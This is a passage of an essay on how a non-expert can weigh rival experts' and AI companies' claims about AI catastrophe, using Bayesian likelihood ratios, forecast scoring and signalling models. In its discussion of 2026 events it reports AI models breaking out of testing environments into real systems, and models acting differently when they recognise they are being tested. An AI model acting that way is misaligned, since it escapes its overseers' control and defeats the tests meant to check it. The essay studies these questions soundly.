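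Anderson's ladder also assumes that the aide knows which field a claim belongs to. The claim that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year belongs to several fields. Forecasters and people who build and test models can best predict what agents will be able to do by then. Security specialists know more about whether the agents could break into enough computers and resist removal. Safety researchers study whether agents would attempt a takeover and whether training could prevent it. Policy specialists know how quickly governments could respond.

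The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne has written about "epistemic trespassing", which Levy defines as a genuine expert trying to settle a question in someone else's field by relying on her own assessment. For example, an expert on the evolution of viruses usually lacks the training to say whether a lockdown's benefits outweigh its costs. According to Levy, Ballantyne allows that a trespasser's skills sometimes transfer to the new field. Levy would still treat trespassers as unreliable when they contradict the field's own experts, unless the field shows clear signs of corruption.

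By this standard, almost anyone who asserts the whole claim about the swarm is trespassing on some field outside their expertise. An engineer who replies that somebody would simply switch the agents off is trespassing too, since that reply is partly a claim about security and institutions.

The aide can handle this by letting each expert change her mind only about the part he knows. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that agents will be capable enough, a 20% chance that capable agents would attempt a takeover, and a 50% chance that an attempt would succeed. The probability of the whole claim is then 5%. If a model builder fully convinces her that the agents will be capable enough, it rises to 10%, which is the most she can justify from his word on capability alone, however eminent he is.

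A well-placed reassurance can have a larger effect. If a safety researcher persuades her that the chance of an attempt is only 1%, her credence falls from 5% to 0.25%. A reassurance about one part can make the whole route to disaster unlikely, while a warning about one part still leaves the others in doubt. The reassurance doesn't cover other routes, such as people deliberately directing agents to attack.

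### Does skepticism come from unfamiliarity?

Distinguished AI researchers disagree enormously about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. Field tested whether such differences are related to how much people know about AI safety research.

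Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included doctoral students, LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship program. About 66% of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only 9%, or at most about ten people, were safety researchers.

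Respondents rated their familiarity with four machine-learning concepts and four safety concepts. Many knew little about safety research. Some 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. For "scalable oversight", meaning methods of supervising AI systems that become more capable than people, the figures were 58% and 23%. Only 2% were as unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical technique.

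Field found that 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. Opinions fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. People who knew less about safety concepts tended to see AI as a controllable tool. Among those less familiar with scalable oversight, 41% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 15% of those who knew the concept.

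Field suggests that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. But familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The comparison about turning AI off also rests on few people, since 15% of the respondents who knew scalable oversight is about four people.

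The link may also reflect selection. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and those who remain unconvinced after reading have less reason to stay in the field. People who know what Mars in retrograde means probably believe in astrology more than others do, but this is not evidence for astrology. Grundmann similarly points out that astrologers and alchemists successfully taught their subjects without having any real expertise. Safety researchers may also account for much of Field's correlation. If all ten or so in Field's survey knew instrumental convergence well, they would make up more than two-fifths of the respondents who did.

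Two other results make the survey harder to use against skeptics. Field asked each respondent to read a short passage. Most read a warning about technology, and the rest read a news article that did not mention catastrophe. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not by enough to show that the passages had an effect. If skepticism came mainly from ignorance of the arguments, we might expect a larger shift, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts, so a skeptic could just as easily blame their worry on ignorance of engineering.

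The aide can still judge individual speakers by their familiarity with the subject. A critic who can explain instrumental convergence and rejects it tells her more than one who has never heard of it. She can test someone who warns of AI risk the same way, by checking whether he can explain how companies train the systems he fears.

### Grading forecasts

Goldman thinks a track record may be a novice's best evidence about an expert. But if she cannot tell whether the expert's present claims are true, it is hard to see how she could judge his past ones. Goldman answers that an esoteric statement, which only experts can assess, can become exoteric, so that novices can check it too. Ordinary people in 2000 could not say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a driver who can't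 repair her car can see whether it starts after the mechanic has finished.

Amodei's warning of September 2026 gave a time frame of six months to a year, which means between March and September 2027. However, he warned only of what *might* happen *unless* companies did more about safeguards. If nothing has happened by then, he can say that the safeguards worked or that he described only a possibility. Levy finds the same difficulty in judging mechanics, because new brake pads that work well do not show that the old ones needed replacing. The aide should give more weight to forecasts with a date, a measurable outcome and a probability.

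One way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score. In the version that Huang, in *Track Records*, uses for yes-or-no events, it is:

1 − (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A bold forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.99 if it happens and 0.19 if it doesn't. A cautious one who gives it a 60% chance scores 0.84 and 0.64 respectively. If events of this kind happen 90% of the time, the bold forecaster averages 0.91 and the cautious one 0.82. If they happen 60% of the time, the cautious forecaster averages 0.76 and the bold one 0.67. Over many forecasts, a person earns a good score by being accurate, not simply by being bold or cautious.

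Luck matters a great deal when someone has made only a few forecasts. If 100 people guess the answers to five yes-or-no questions about AI, about three will get all five right. Suppose that one commentator in twenty has real skill and gets 80% of such questions right, while the others guess. A commentator who gets five out of five then has about a 36% chance of being skilled, and one who gets ten out of ten has about an 85% chance. Correct answers to open-ended questions are better evidence because they are harder to guess. Goldman gives the example of a doctor who picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands.

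Huang used a computer simulation to show that even complete and accurate records can mislead a community. Simulated scientists tried to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, they tossed the coin once and forecast the next toss, and everyone could see everyone else's average score. When they adjusted their opinions toward those of the best performers, they became less accurate overall than when they relied only on their own tosses. Others' trust in a scientist also became a much less reliable sign of accuracy. Some scientists had been lucky early on and others had copied them, which made everyone's forecasts too similar to distinguish the scientists by their records.

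Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited until the 51st round before consulting the records. Huang contrasts her results with a more optimistic model by Bruner and Holman, in which people learn slowly whom to consult and end up listening to the most reliable. Real science is far more complicated than tossing a coin, but the simulation is a reason for the aide to be wary of anyone famous for one early success in predicting AI. That person may have been lucky, and the experts who now agree with him may have been impressed by the same success.

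### From next year's models to extinction

A good record of predicting what AI systems will be able to do next year is only weak evidence for a claim about extinction. Capability is just one part of such a claim, and the record is little evidence of whether agents would attempt a takeover or whether anyone would stop them. So even a perfect capability forecaster could raise the aide's credence in the swarm claim only from 5% to 10%. Huang notes that success in making electric cars might be evidence of future success in making electric helicopters, but the less similar two tasks are, the less one can infer from the first about the second.

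The aide also cannot grade forecasts of extinction directly, because nobody would be left to grade one that came true. Predictions that nothing terrible will happen can easily hold for years, even when the danger is real. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at zero. The first would expect about a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second would expect a 100% chance. Ten such years would therefore favor the second expert only slightly, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.9 for the first expert's view against the second's.

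Capability forecasts matter more when a speaker's conclusion depends directly on them. In Field's survey, 42% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI that outdoes the best human scientists at research, is too far away to be worth worrying about. The aide has good reason to discount this reassurance from a speaker who has repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve. She should likewise discount a warning that depends on rapid progress if the speaker has repeatedly predicted breakthroughs too early.

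### The "No Trespassing!" objection

Levy accepts that Goldman's five sources are relevant to whether an expert is reliable, and that people already use them. But he argues that novices can't rely on them to work out whom to trust, because applying them well takes expertise. For example, to judge whether scientists agree for good reasons, a novice must know how much researchers in that field should rely on one another. People with impressive credentials also appear on both sides of long-running disputes. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported the campaign to cast doubt on climate science.

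It can take expertise even to identify a trespasser. The physicist William Happer denies that humans are causing climate change, and one philosopher classifies him as a trespasser. But Levy points out that climate science draws heavily on physics, so being a physicist does not prove that Happer is outside his field. The boundaries of expertise on AI catastrophe are even less clear. Levy concludes that a novice who chooses between rival experts is also engaged in a kind of trespassing, and that this is at least as unreliable as trespassing by an expert.

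Levy argues that people use credentials and similar signs to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust the professors they employ. Viewers of Fox News and readers of the New York Times are both being sensible when they trust someone their usual source introduces as an expert, but doing so misleads them if the source is unreliable. Levy therefore thinks philosophers have little useful advice for novices. He would prefer to make reliable sources easier to recognize, much as regulation and trade associations helped buyers once they could no longer know every seller personally.

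One possible answer comes from Grundmann, who recommends that laypeople start by trusting science to select competent people, withdraw that trust if they learn that science is breaking its own standards, and otherwise follow the view most scientists agree on. Levy could reply that this is just another way of extending trust. It also gives the aide no view to follow on AI catastrophe, because experts have not reached agreement.

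A better answer is that the aide needs less from these signs than Levy demands, because she is not trying to prove that she trusts well and others trust badly. If the signs point to the better-informed side 60% of the time, their likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would raise a credence of 9% to about 13%. Levy gives reasons to expect mistakes but does not measure how often they happen. His argument is still a reason for her to keep the ratios small, especially where someone has an incentive to fake the signs.

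Some checks also require very little expertise. The aide can see whether a speaker has responded to a well-known objection, whether he has ever published on the subject, and whether an event he predicted happened by the date he gave. Levy replies that if a record is that easy to read, people will already have used it and the dispute will be over. This argument is persuasive for climate change, which people have debated for decades, but less so for AI, where new forecasts keep coming due and the public has had little time to absorb the results.

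Levy's objection is strongest if the aide uses such checks to say which side is right about catastrophe. She can instead say which part of a claim each speaker is well placed to judge. For example, she can tell her employer that Amodei is well placed to know what his company's agents can do, but no better placed than many others to know whether governments would respond in time.

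## Weighing what the speaker gains or loses by speaking

Someone well placed to know about a danger may still have reasons to exaggerate or hide it. Amodei knows what Anthropic's agents can do, but he also owns part of Anthropic. The aide needs to work out how far to discount his word because of that. Economists have studied this problem with models in which one person knows something and another must decide whether to believe him.

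### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement the speaker can make without losing anything, whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the speaker and listener want slightly different things, the speaker can tell the listener only roughly where the truth lies, by naming the part of a range that contains it.

Suppose a danger is equally likely to be any size from 0 to 100, and the council wants its spending to match. An expert knows the exact size but always wants the council to spend 10 points more than that. If the council believed his exact figures, he would add 10 to each of them, so it cannot believe them. It can still believe him if he says only whether the danger is "low", meaning below 30, or "high", meaning above 30. The council then spends 15 when he says "low" and 65 when he says "high", the midpoints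 of the two ranges. If the danger is exactly 30, he wants spending of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so he has no reason to lie. If he wanted 25 points too much, no dividing line would work, and the council could learn nothing from him.

According to a general theorem in lecture notes from Columbia University, every game of this kind has a maximum number of parts into which the speaker can divide the range, and any smaller number, down to one, is also possible. With only one part, the listener ignores the speaker, who then has no reason to say anything useful. The model gives the aide some reason to trust an interested speaker's rough description of a risk more than his exact figures.

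A costly signal is an act that is informative because someone who did not believe what it conveys would lose too much by doing it. The standard example comes from Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Suppose some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. She pays 2 to anyone with a certificate and 1 to everyone else. Getting the certificate takes effort worth 0.75 to an able worker and 1.5 to a less able one. Only the able workers get it, because the extra 1 in pay is worth more than their effort but less than the effort a less able worker would need. The employer can therefore tell who is able by who has a certificate, even if the course teaches nothing.

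A sacrifice by someone who warns about AI is evidence of belief only if a person who did not believe the warning would have been less willing to make that sacrifice. In the same way, if the certificate took 0.75 of effort from everybody, everybody would get one and the employer would learn nothing from it.

### Three people who give the same warning

Suppose the aide thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real (odds of 1 to 9), and then hears a warning about it. How much she should change her estimate depends on how often that sort of speaker would warn if the danger were real and how often if it were not. The figures below are invented.

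| The speaker | Would warn if the danger is real | Would warn if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Her credence after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% |
| Profits from warning | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 12% |
| Loses by warning | 30% | 2% | 15 | 63% |

A speaker who loses by warning usually keeps quiet even about real dangers, but his warning counts the most because only 2% of such people would warn of a danger that did not exist. If 10% would, the likelihood ratio would fall to 3 and the non-expert's credence would rise only to 25%.

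A speaker's profit motive takes away most of a warning's weight, but it does not make the danger less likely than it seemed before the warning. This gives the aide one way to distinguish the legitimate and illegitimate ad hominem arguments that Bondy (2016) discusses in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*. A critic who points out that an executive profits can fairly lower the aide's estimate from 31% to 12%, but he needs a further argument to lower it below 10%, her estimate before the warning.

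One such argument is that companies hide real dangers to avoid lawsuits and boast only about imaginary ones. If a company would warn 30% of the time when the danger was real and 60% when it was not, its warning should lower her credence to about 5%. But the events of 2026 fit this argument poorly. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and into real computer systems. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations.

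The aide often cannot tell whether a speaker gains or loses by warning. Suppose she thinks an executive is equally likely to gain or lose. People who profit from warnings give them far more often, so once she has heard one, there is a 94% chance that it came from someone who profits. She should therefore give the 12% estimate for a speaker who gains much more weight than the 63% estimate for one who loses, which results in about 15%. A simple average would give about 37%.

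### Four charges against the companies

Critics made several different charges against the AI companies in 2026, sometimes together. Evidence for one charge is not always evidence for another.

One charge against people who warn about AI risk is that they are hyping the technology. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues that the warnings help sell AI, whether or not the people giving them intend this, because a technology able to wipe out civilization sounds as if it could easily handle a customer's email. He grants that the risks can be real too. He also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes that include entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Companies that pay to reach ordinary customers therefore seem to talk about things other than danger, which makes the charge less convincing for those customers, though it may still hold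 for investors.

Another charge is distraction. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Los Angeles Times, that talk of existential risk pushes aside present dangers, such as military systems that already kill people. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, makes a similar point in Daily Sabah, listing job losses, surveillance and growing concentrations of power. They could be right even if the warnings are sincere and true, because the charge is about how the public should divide its attention. It therefore gives the aide no reason to change how much she believes the warnings.

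The charge of regulatory capture is that companies want rules that only they can meet. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to sideline competitors, and Daily Sabah reports that Yann LeCun has made a similar argument. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, says the biggest companies are building a "moat" and using safety to justify it. Conrad Stosz, who once led the federal agency that tests AI models, gave the charge some support when he told the Associated Press that the companies are promising to choose their own evaluators rather than asking for more oversight from that agency. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company has been calling for regulation for years. That is weak evidence against the charge, because a company seeking protection from competitors would also have called for regulation.

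The last charge is that the companies were raising money. Both filed preliminary papers in early June 2026 for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Gary Marcus, an academic known for criticizing AI hype, said their talk of a slowdown looked to him like "pre-IPO marketing" aimed at a public backlash. Daily Sabah also describes a proposal by Anthropic to suspend the most advanced development worldwide, provided that no competitor takes advantage of the pause. Few people expect that condition to be met soon, so Anthropic probably risks little by making the proposal.

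Some people distrust the companies' motives but still take the danger seriously. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs an organization that warns about AI, thinks the danger is real, but he told the Associated Press that the companies' recent talk is a way to "dissipate and redirect" political will.

### What was at stake in the share sale

Anthropic's financial motive is easy to document. It filed its IPO papers publicly on October 26, 2026, a few weeks after Amodei's essay calling for slower development. The Korea Times' *Anthropic files for potentially biggest IPO ever despite CEO's AI risk warning* (2026) reports that the seven founders together owned nearly 500 million shares. At the November offering price of $83, those shares were worth about $41 billion. If Amodei's warnings raised the price by even 1%, the founders gained about $400 million.

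Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed at just over $97 on November 19, the first day of trading.

In September 2026, Sam Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had a lot to do on safety. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quoted him as calling it an "ill-advised moment", and *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reported the delay the same day.

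By delaying, OpenAI put off a chance to raise a great deal of money, which is some evidence that it believes its own warnings. That evidence is weaker because OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, so a company that did not believe its own warnings might have waited too. In November, its president, Greg Brockman, said that the first two quarters of 2026 had been "pretty rough" for its business with other companies. He added that growth had picked up in the third quarter and that OpenAI could be ready to go public in 2027 (Perez, 2026, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*).

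### Testing Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered the critics in October 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He calls their stories "clearly false" and gives three reasons: AI experts outside the big companies are just as worried, the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

To show that outsiders worry too, he cites a survey of AI researchers, mostly academics, and the views of Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning. This gives the aide other sources to consider, though it doesn't restore any weight to what the executives say. She can listen to these outsiders while treating Amodei's warnings as nearly worthless, in which case the dispute over his motives hardly matters to her.

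She should still ask what the outsiders stand to gain. Alexander counts Hinton as unaffiliated, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Others Alexander mentions have founded or joined nonprofits that warn about AI, and they might lose funding or an audience if they stopped worrying. Sacks calls such groups the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Their stakes are tiny compared with $41 billion, but a salary matters to the person who earns it. Academics with no role in either camp come closest to the table's speaker with no stake.

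Alexander cites warnings that founders of AI companies gave before they started those companies. Amodei took part in a 62-page debate on how to deal with superintelligent AI in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an employee at OpenAI, he worried on a podcast about whether competing organizations could be made to cooperate on safety. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had any AI business. In February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman may already have been thinking about OpenAI by then, but in 2013 Amodei can hardly have been protecting a company that he founded eight years later.

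These dates are strong evidence against the claim that the leaders invented their fears to sell shares. But they don't rule out that money has affected how loudly or how often the leaders now express those fears, since an executive can believe a warning and still time it for profit.

The dates also don't rule out selection. People who think AI will be powerful enough to end the world have an unusual reason to join the industry, and some want to build AI first so that others don't build it badly. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic partly because they worried about safety. Suppose that 10% of the people who could start an AI company believe in the danger, and that believers are nine times as likely as the rest to start one. Half of founders would then be believers, so the aide would find a worried industry whether or not the danger is real.

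The early warnings also weaken the common argument that AI executives must be worried because of something they have seen in their laboratories. Amodei was already worried in 2013, when there was little to see. The more convincingly Alexander shows that the leaders have always believed in the danger, the less the aide can infer about recent evidence from their belief. She would learn more from a leader who used to dismiss the danger and changed his mind after working with the systems.

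Alexander's claim that the plots would be foolish is harder to judge. Such a plan could backfire in obvious ways. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing" (2026) reports that a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors, devoted 80 of its 261 pages to risks. Trevor Noren, of the investment research firm Sage Road Research, told the newspaper that ordinary investors had "every reason to question that path".

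Anthropic's risk section had grown to 97 pages by November, but investors were eager to buy. NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reports that by the fourth day of the sales campaign they had ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic was offering. Anthropic increased the number of shares and sold them above the planned range of $70 to $78. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the warnings. The offer valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion people were discussing in early October. Investors may also have skimmed the risk section, because companies have legal reasons to disclose anything that could go wrong. SpaceX's risk section ran to 37 pages by one count.

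So warning investors about extinction was not obviously foolish, and this part of Alexander's reply is weaker than the others. It also means that the warnings hurt Anthropic less than one might have guessed, which makes them weaker evidence that the company believes them. Alexander's reply to the charge of regulatory capture is stronger. A company hoping for protective rules in 2026 would have had to get them from a president who calls talk of AI's risks to humanity a "hoax". Rolfes could reply that the companies are hoping for a friendlier government after the midterm elections.

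### Words after the sale

Anthropic would have had less reason to continue its warnings after its IPO if they were only a way to sell shares. On the day trading began, Amodei again named losing control of AI systems as a risk. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his promise to pace the training and release of AI systems for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe.

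That is some evidence of Amodei's sincerity, though not much. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell their shares, so they still have a motive to keep the price high. They also control 50.1% of the votes, so outside shareholders cannot remove him for saying things they dislike. His warnings after November 2027 will be better evidence, if he is free to sell by then.

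Anthropic would give stronger evidence that it believes in the danger if it kept the promise at great expense. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and must pay nearly $70 billion of that within 12 months. It made $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a long delay to a new model would hurt it badly. A company that did not believe in the danger would be very unlikely to choose such a delay. By its own account, Anthropic has already made a smaller sacrifice of this kind by limiting the release of its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. NDTV Profit notes that this may have cost it revenue in the short term. A skeptic could answer that Anthropic gets excellent publicity from saying a model is too dangerous to release.

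### Reassurances from people with a stake

The aide should ask the same questions about people who say there is little to fear. Suppose a speaker profits from reassuring the public and would do so 90% of the time if AI were safe and 75% of the time if it were dangerous. If the aide initially thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is dangerous, his reassurance should lower her estimate only to about 8.5%. The same words from someone with no stake, who would say them 80% of the time if AI were safe and 20% of the time if it were dangerous, should lower her estimate from 10% to 2.7%.

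Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use. In a phone call he took on stage at a conference, he told President Trump he agreed that there had been too much alarm about AI and that companies could choose to pace themselves. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if governments forced AI companies to slow down. Nvidia was also among the investors who put $26 billion into Anthropic alongside the public offering, so if the hype charge is right, Huang gains from Anthropic's warnings too. But chip sales are his more obvious interest, and they place him among the speakers who profit from reassurance. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta builds its own AI models, would also belong in that group if he told the aide that a slowdown was unnecessary.

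LeCun says he isn't worried, and Alexander points out that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. But Alexander's defense of Amodei also applies to LeCun, who was dismissing the danger before he had that company and so did not invent his view to protect it. He worked for Meta at the time, which is a reason for some doubt, but his record makes him a more useful witness than Huang. Selection may also have played a part, since a researcher who expected AI to kill everyone might have hesitated to build it.

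Government officials also have interests of their own. Trump says that talk of risks to humanity is designed to help China. The Associated Press reports that AI has been a major driver of recent U.S. economic growth, and that Trump has made deals that tie the economy more closely to Silicon Valley's success. A president usually wants growth to continue while he is in office, so he has a reason to play down anything that might slow it. Sacks is a venture capitalist as well as a presidential adviser. The aide should give little weight to either man's denial.

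But their motives do not make the danger more likely. Someone who concludes from Huang's reassurance that he must be hiding something is making the critics' mistake in reverse.

The most persuasive reassurance would come from someone who loses by giving it, such as the head of a safety charity who announced that the danger had passed and closed the charity. If that person would do this 30% of the time when AI was safe and only 2% when it was not, the aide's credence that AI is dangerous should fall from 10% to 0.7%.

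### What a resignation shows

Several researchers have given up jobs at AI companies to warn the public. Critics find it harder to accuse them of having a commercial motive, and journalists often report what they sacrificed. The documented sacrifices vary considerably.

Hinton left Google in 2023 to raise awareness of the danger full-time, and he put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 10% to 50%. He gave up a job, but Alexander doesn't mention him giving up any money. Researchers who have left Google over safety generally did so after years of work and had presumably received their shares by then, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). By 2023, Hinton also had a Turing Award and no longer needed to prove himself. Perhaps most notably, he was warning people about his own life's work, which most people would find painful.

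Kokotajlo took a more clearly defined risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity (shares, or rights to shares, that he had earned as pay). His refusal is evidence of sincerity whether or not he eventually lost the money, because he made the decision while he could still lose it, and an employee who didn't believe the warnings would have had good reason to sign. He now says there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone.

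Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post on X accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any equity. Alexander may be right that he probably gave up millions of dollars, but Axios gives no figure, and the account of what he gave up is Coxon's own. He also kept his equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before, and it is hard to say which way this biases him. His post may have made those shares more valuable if alarm makes AI companies look powerful, or less valuable if it leads to strict regulation.

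Resigning can also benefit the speaker. Coxon's post had over 115 million views within about a day, and Kokotajlo now leads an organization devoted to the subject. Few people would give up millions of dollars for attention alone, but the aide should still weigh such gains against the losses.

These resignations show fairly clearly that the speakers meant what they said, but much less about whether they were right. The table's figure of 63% assumed that people who lose by warning almost never warn of a danger that does not exist. That assumption rules out honest mistakes as well as lies, while a sacrifice rules out only lies. Suppose insiders come to believe in the danger 60% of the time if it is real and 30% if it is not. Then even perfect proof of an insider's sincerity has a likelihood ratio of only 2, which raises the aide's credence from 10% to 18%.

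She should also consider how many people could have resigned. If the companies employ 5,000 researchers, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of quitting in mistaken alarm in a given year, the chance that at least one will do so is over 99%. So she would read about an alarmed researcher almost every year, even if there were nothing to fear.

What a departing employee has seen may be more useful than the fact that he left. Coxon told Axios that AI models know when people are testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact" of the work. Anthropic's prospectus supports this, reporting that some models behaved differently when they appeared to recognize a test. Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but feared it would in future. That fear is only a prediction, whereas he witnessed how the models behave.

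### Why worried experts may keep quiet

People who resign in public are unusual. If speaking up is bad for researchers' reputations, the aide would be wrong to conclude from the silence of thousands of others that most of them think AI is safe.

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who has useful evidence and wants the same thing as the policy maker she advises. Its main example is a social scientist who is not racist but concludes that affirmative action is a bad way to fight racism. If she says so, the policy maker may decide that she is racist and ignore her advice on everything else, so she may recommend a policy she thinks is wrong.

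The model works the same way for AI. Suppose a danger is equally likely to be real or not, and an adviser's evidence is right 75% of the time. The policy maker thinks there is a 50% chance that she is honest and a 50% chance that she is an alarmist who always wants more precaution. If honest advisers report what they find and alarmists always warn, he should update his opinion of her as follows:

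- If she warns and the danger turns out to be real, the chance that she is honest falls to 43%.
- If she warns and the danger turns out not to be real, it falls to 20%.
- If she says there is no danger, it rises to 100%, even if she turns out to be wrong.

Even a correct warning damages the adviser's reputation. When a danger is real, all the alarmists warn about it but only 75% of the honest advisers do, so a warning makes it more likely that the adviser is an alarmist. In Morris's full model, an alarmist may sometimes hide her bias to protect her reputation. This makes the changes in reputation smaller, but a warning still never improves an adviser's reputation.

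An honest adviser who cares enough about future decisions will start to hold back warnings. The policy maker knows this, so he pays less attention to reassurances. A false reassurance then does less harm, which makes giving one even more tempting. Morris proves that if future decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the policy maker learns nothing from what the adviser says today, even though they both want the same thing.

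Reputation can also have benefits in the model. It can lead a biased adviser to tell the truth more often, and it can help the policy maker learn whom to trust. Morris finds that either benefit may outweigh the loss of honest warnings, depending on the case.

His result also depends on the evidence being "soft", meaning that the adviser cannot prove what she saw. If she could prove it, the policy maker could punish lies, giving the adviser a reason to tell the truth. The aide should therefore read little into an expert's silence about whether AI will one day escape human control, because that is a matter of judgment. Silence about whether a particular model broke out of a test last month means more, at least from someone who has the records and is free to release them.

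Some AI experts may fear the opposite reputation. A researcher who finds reassuring evidence may worry that her colleagues will take her for a company mouthpiece. Morris notes that when an audience suspects bias in both directions and there are more than two possible answers, speakers tend to choose moderate ones. The aide might then hear many moderate opinions from people whose private views differ widely. In *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, Loury also argues that having several audiences distorts what sincere people say. But Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, show that concern for their reputations sometimes leads unbiased experts to take an unpopular position.

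Silence can be weak evidence of safety when the speaker would lose by warning. In the earlier figures, such a speaker stays silent 70% of the time if the danger is real and 98% of the time if it is not, so his silence lowers the aide's credence in the danger only from 10% to 7.4%. Silence from a speaker with no stake would lower it to 2.7%. An engineer who holds Anthropic shares and has said nothing in public is more like the speaker who would lose by warning, so the aide should not count him as someone who thinks AI is safe.

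Speaking may have become easier since Coxon resigned. Huamani reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. If more people speak up without damaging their careers, the silence of the rest will be better evidence than it is now.

### Do people discount sources correctly?

This arithmetic is of limited use unless people can reason roughly this way. *Because Hitler did it!* (Harris, Hsu and Madsen, 2012) tested whether they can, using the argument that something is bad because Adolf Hitler favored it, an extreme form of the ad hominem. Textbooks treat this argument as a fallacy. In Bayesian terms (by the rule for updating odds), it can be weak or strong, depending on how much more likely Hitler was to favor a bad thing than a good one. If he favored 60% of bad policies and 20% of good ones, for example, his support would triple the odds that a policy was bad.

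In two of their three experiments, the researchers asked participants to estimate the relevant probabilities and calculated how convincing the argument should be to someone with those estimates. In the third, they told participants how often the different outcomes occurred and based the calculation on those frequencies. Participants' ratings of the argument closely matched the calculations in all three experiments. The match is more impressive because the researchers did not adjust their model to fit the answers. In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, an article on the same theory, Hahn, Harris and Corner say that traditional ways of evaluating arguments do not address the reliability of the source, while the Bayesian approach can take account of it.

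This is encouraging for the aide, who may already discount sources sensibly without calculating anything. But the first two experiments tested only whether people's conclusions fit their own estimates, and those estimates can be badly wrong. Someone can reason consistently and ignore AI executives' warnings because she believes they would give the same ones whatever the truth, or be frightened by them because she believes executives would never risk their companies by exaggerating. In the third experiment, the researchers supplied the correct frequencies. Nobody can do that for the aide, because there is no record of how often the heads of AI companies warn of catastrophes that are not coming.

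## Counting how many independent people agree

The aide can rely less on any one speaker's motives if she finds other people who say the same thing, such as the outside researchers Scott Alexander cites. But people who agree may have copied one another or learned from the same teacher, and then counting them can badly mislead her. She needs their opinions to be conditionally independent, which means that if she already knew whether the claim was true, learning one person's opinion would not help her predict another's.

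### What a second believer adds

Goldman works this out with likelihood ratios. Call the claim H, and suppose that an expert, X, believes it. X's belief has this ratio:

P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)

If a second expert, Y, also believes H, the aide should multiply X's ratio by another one:

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

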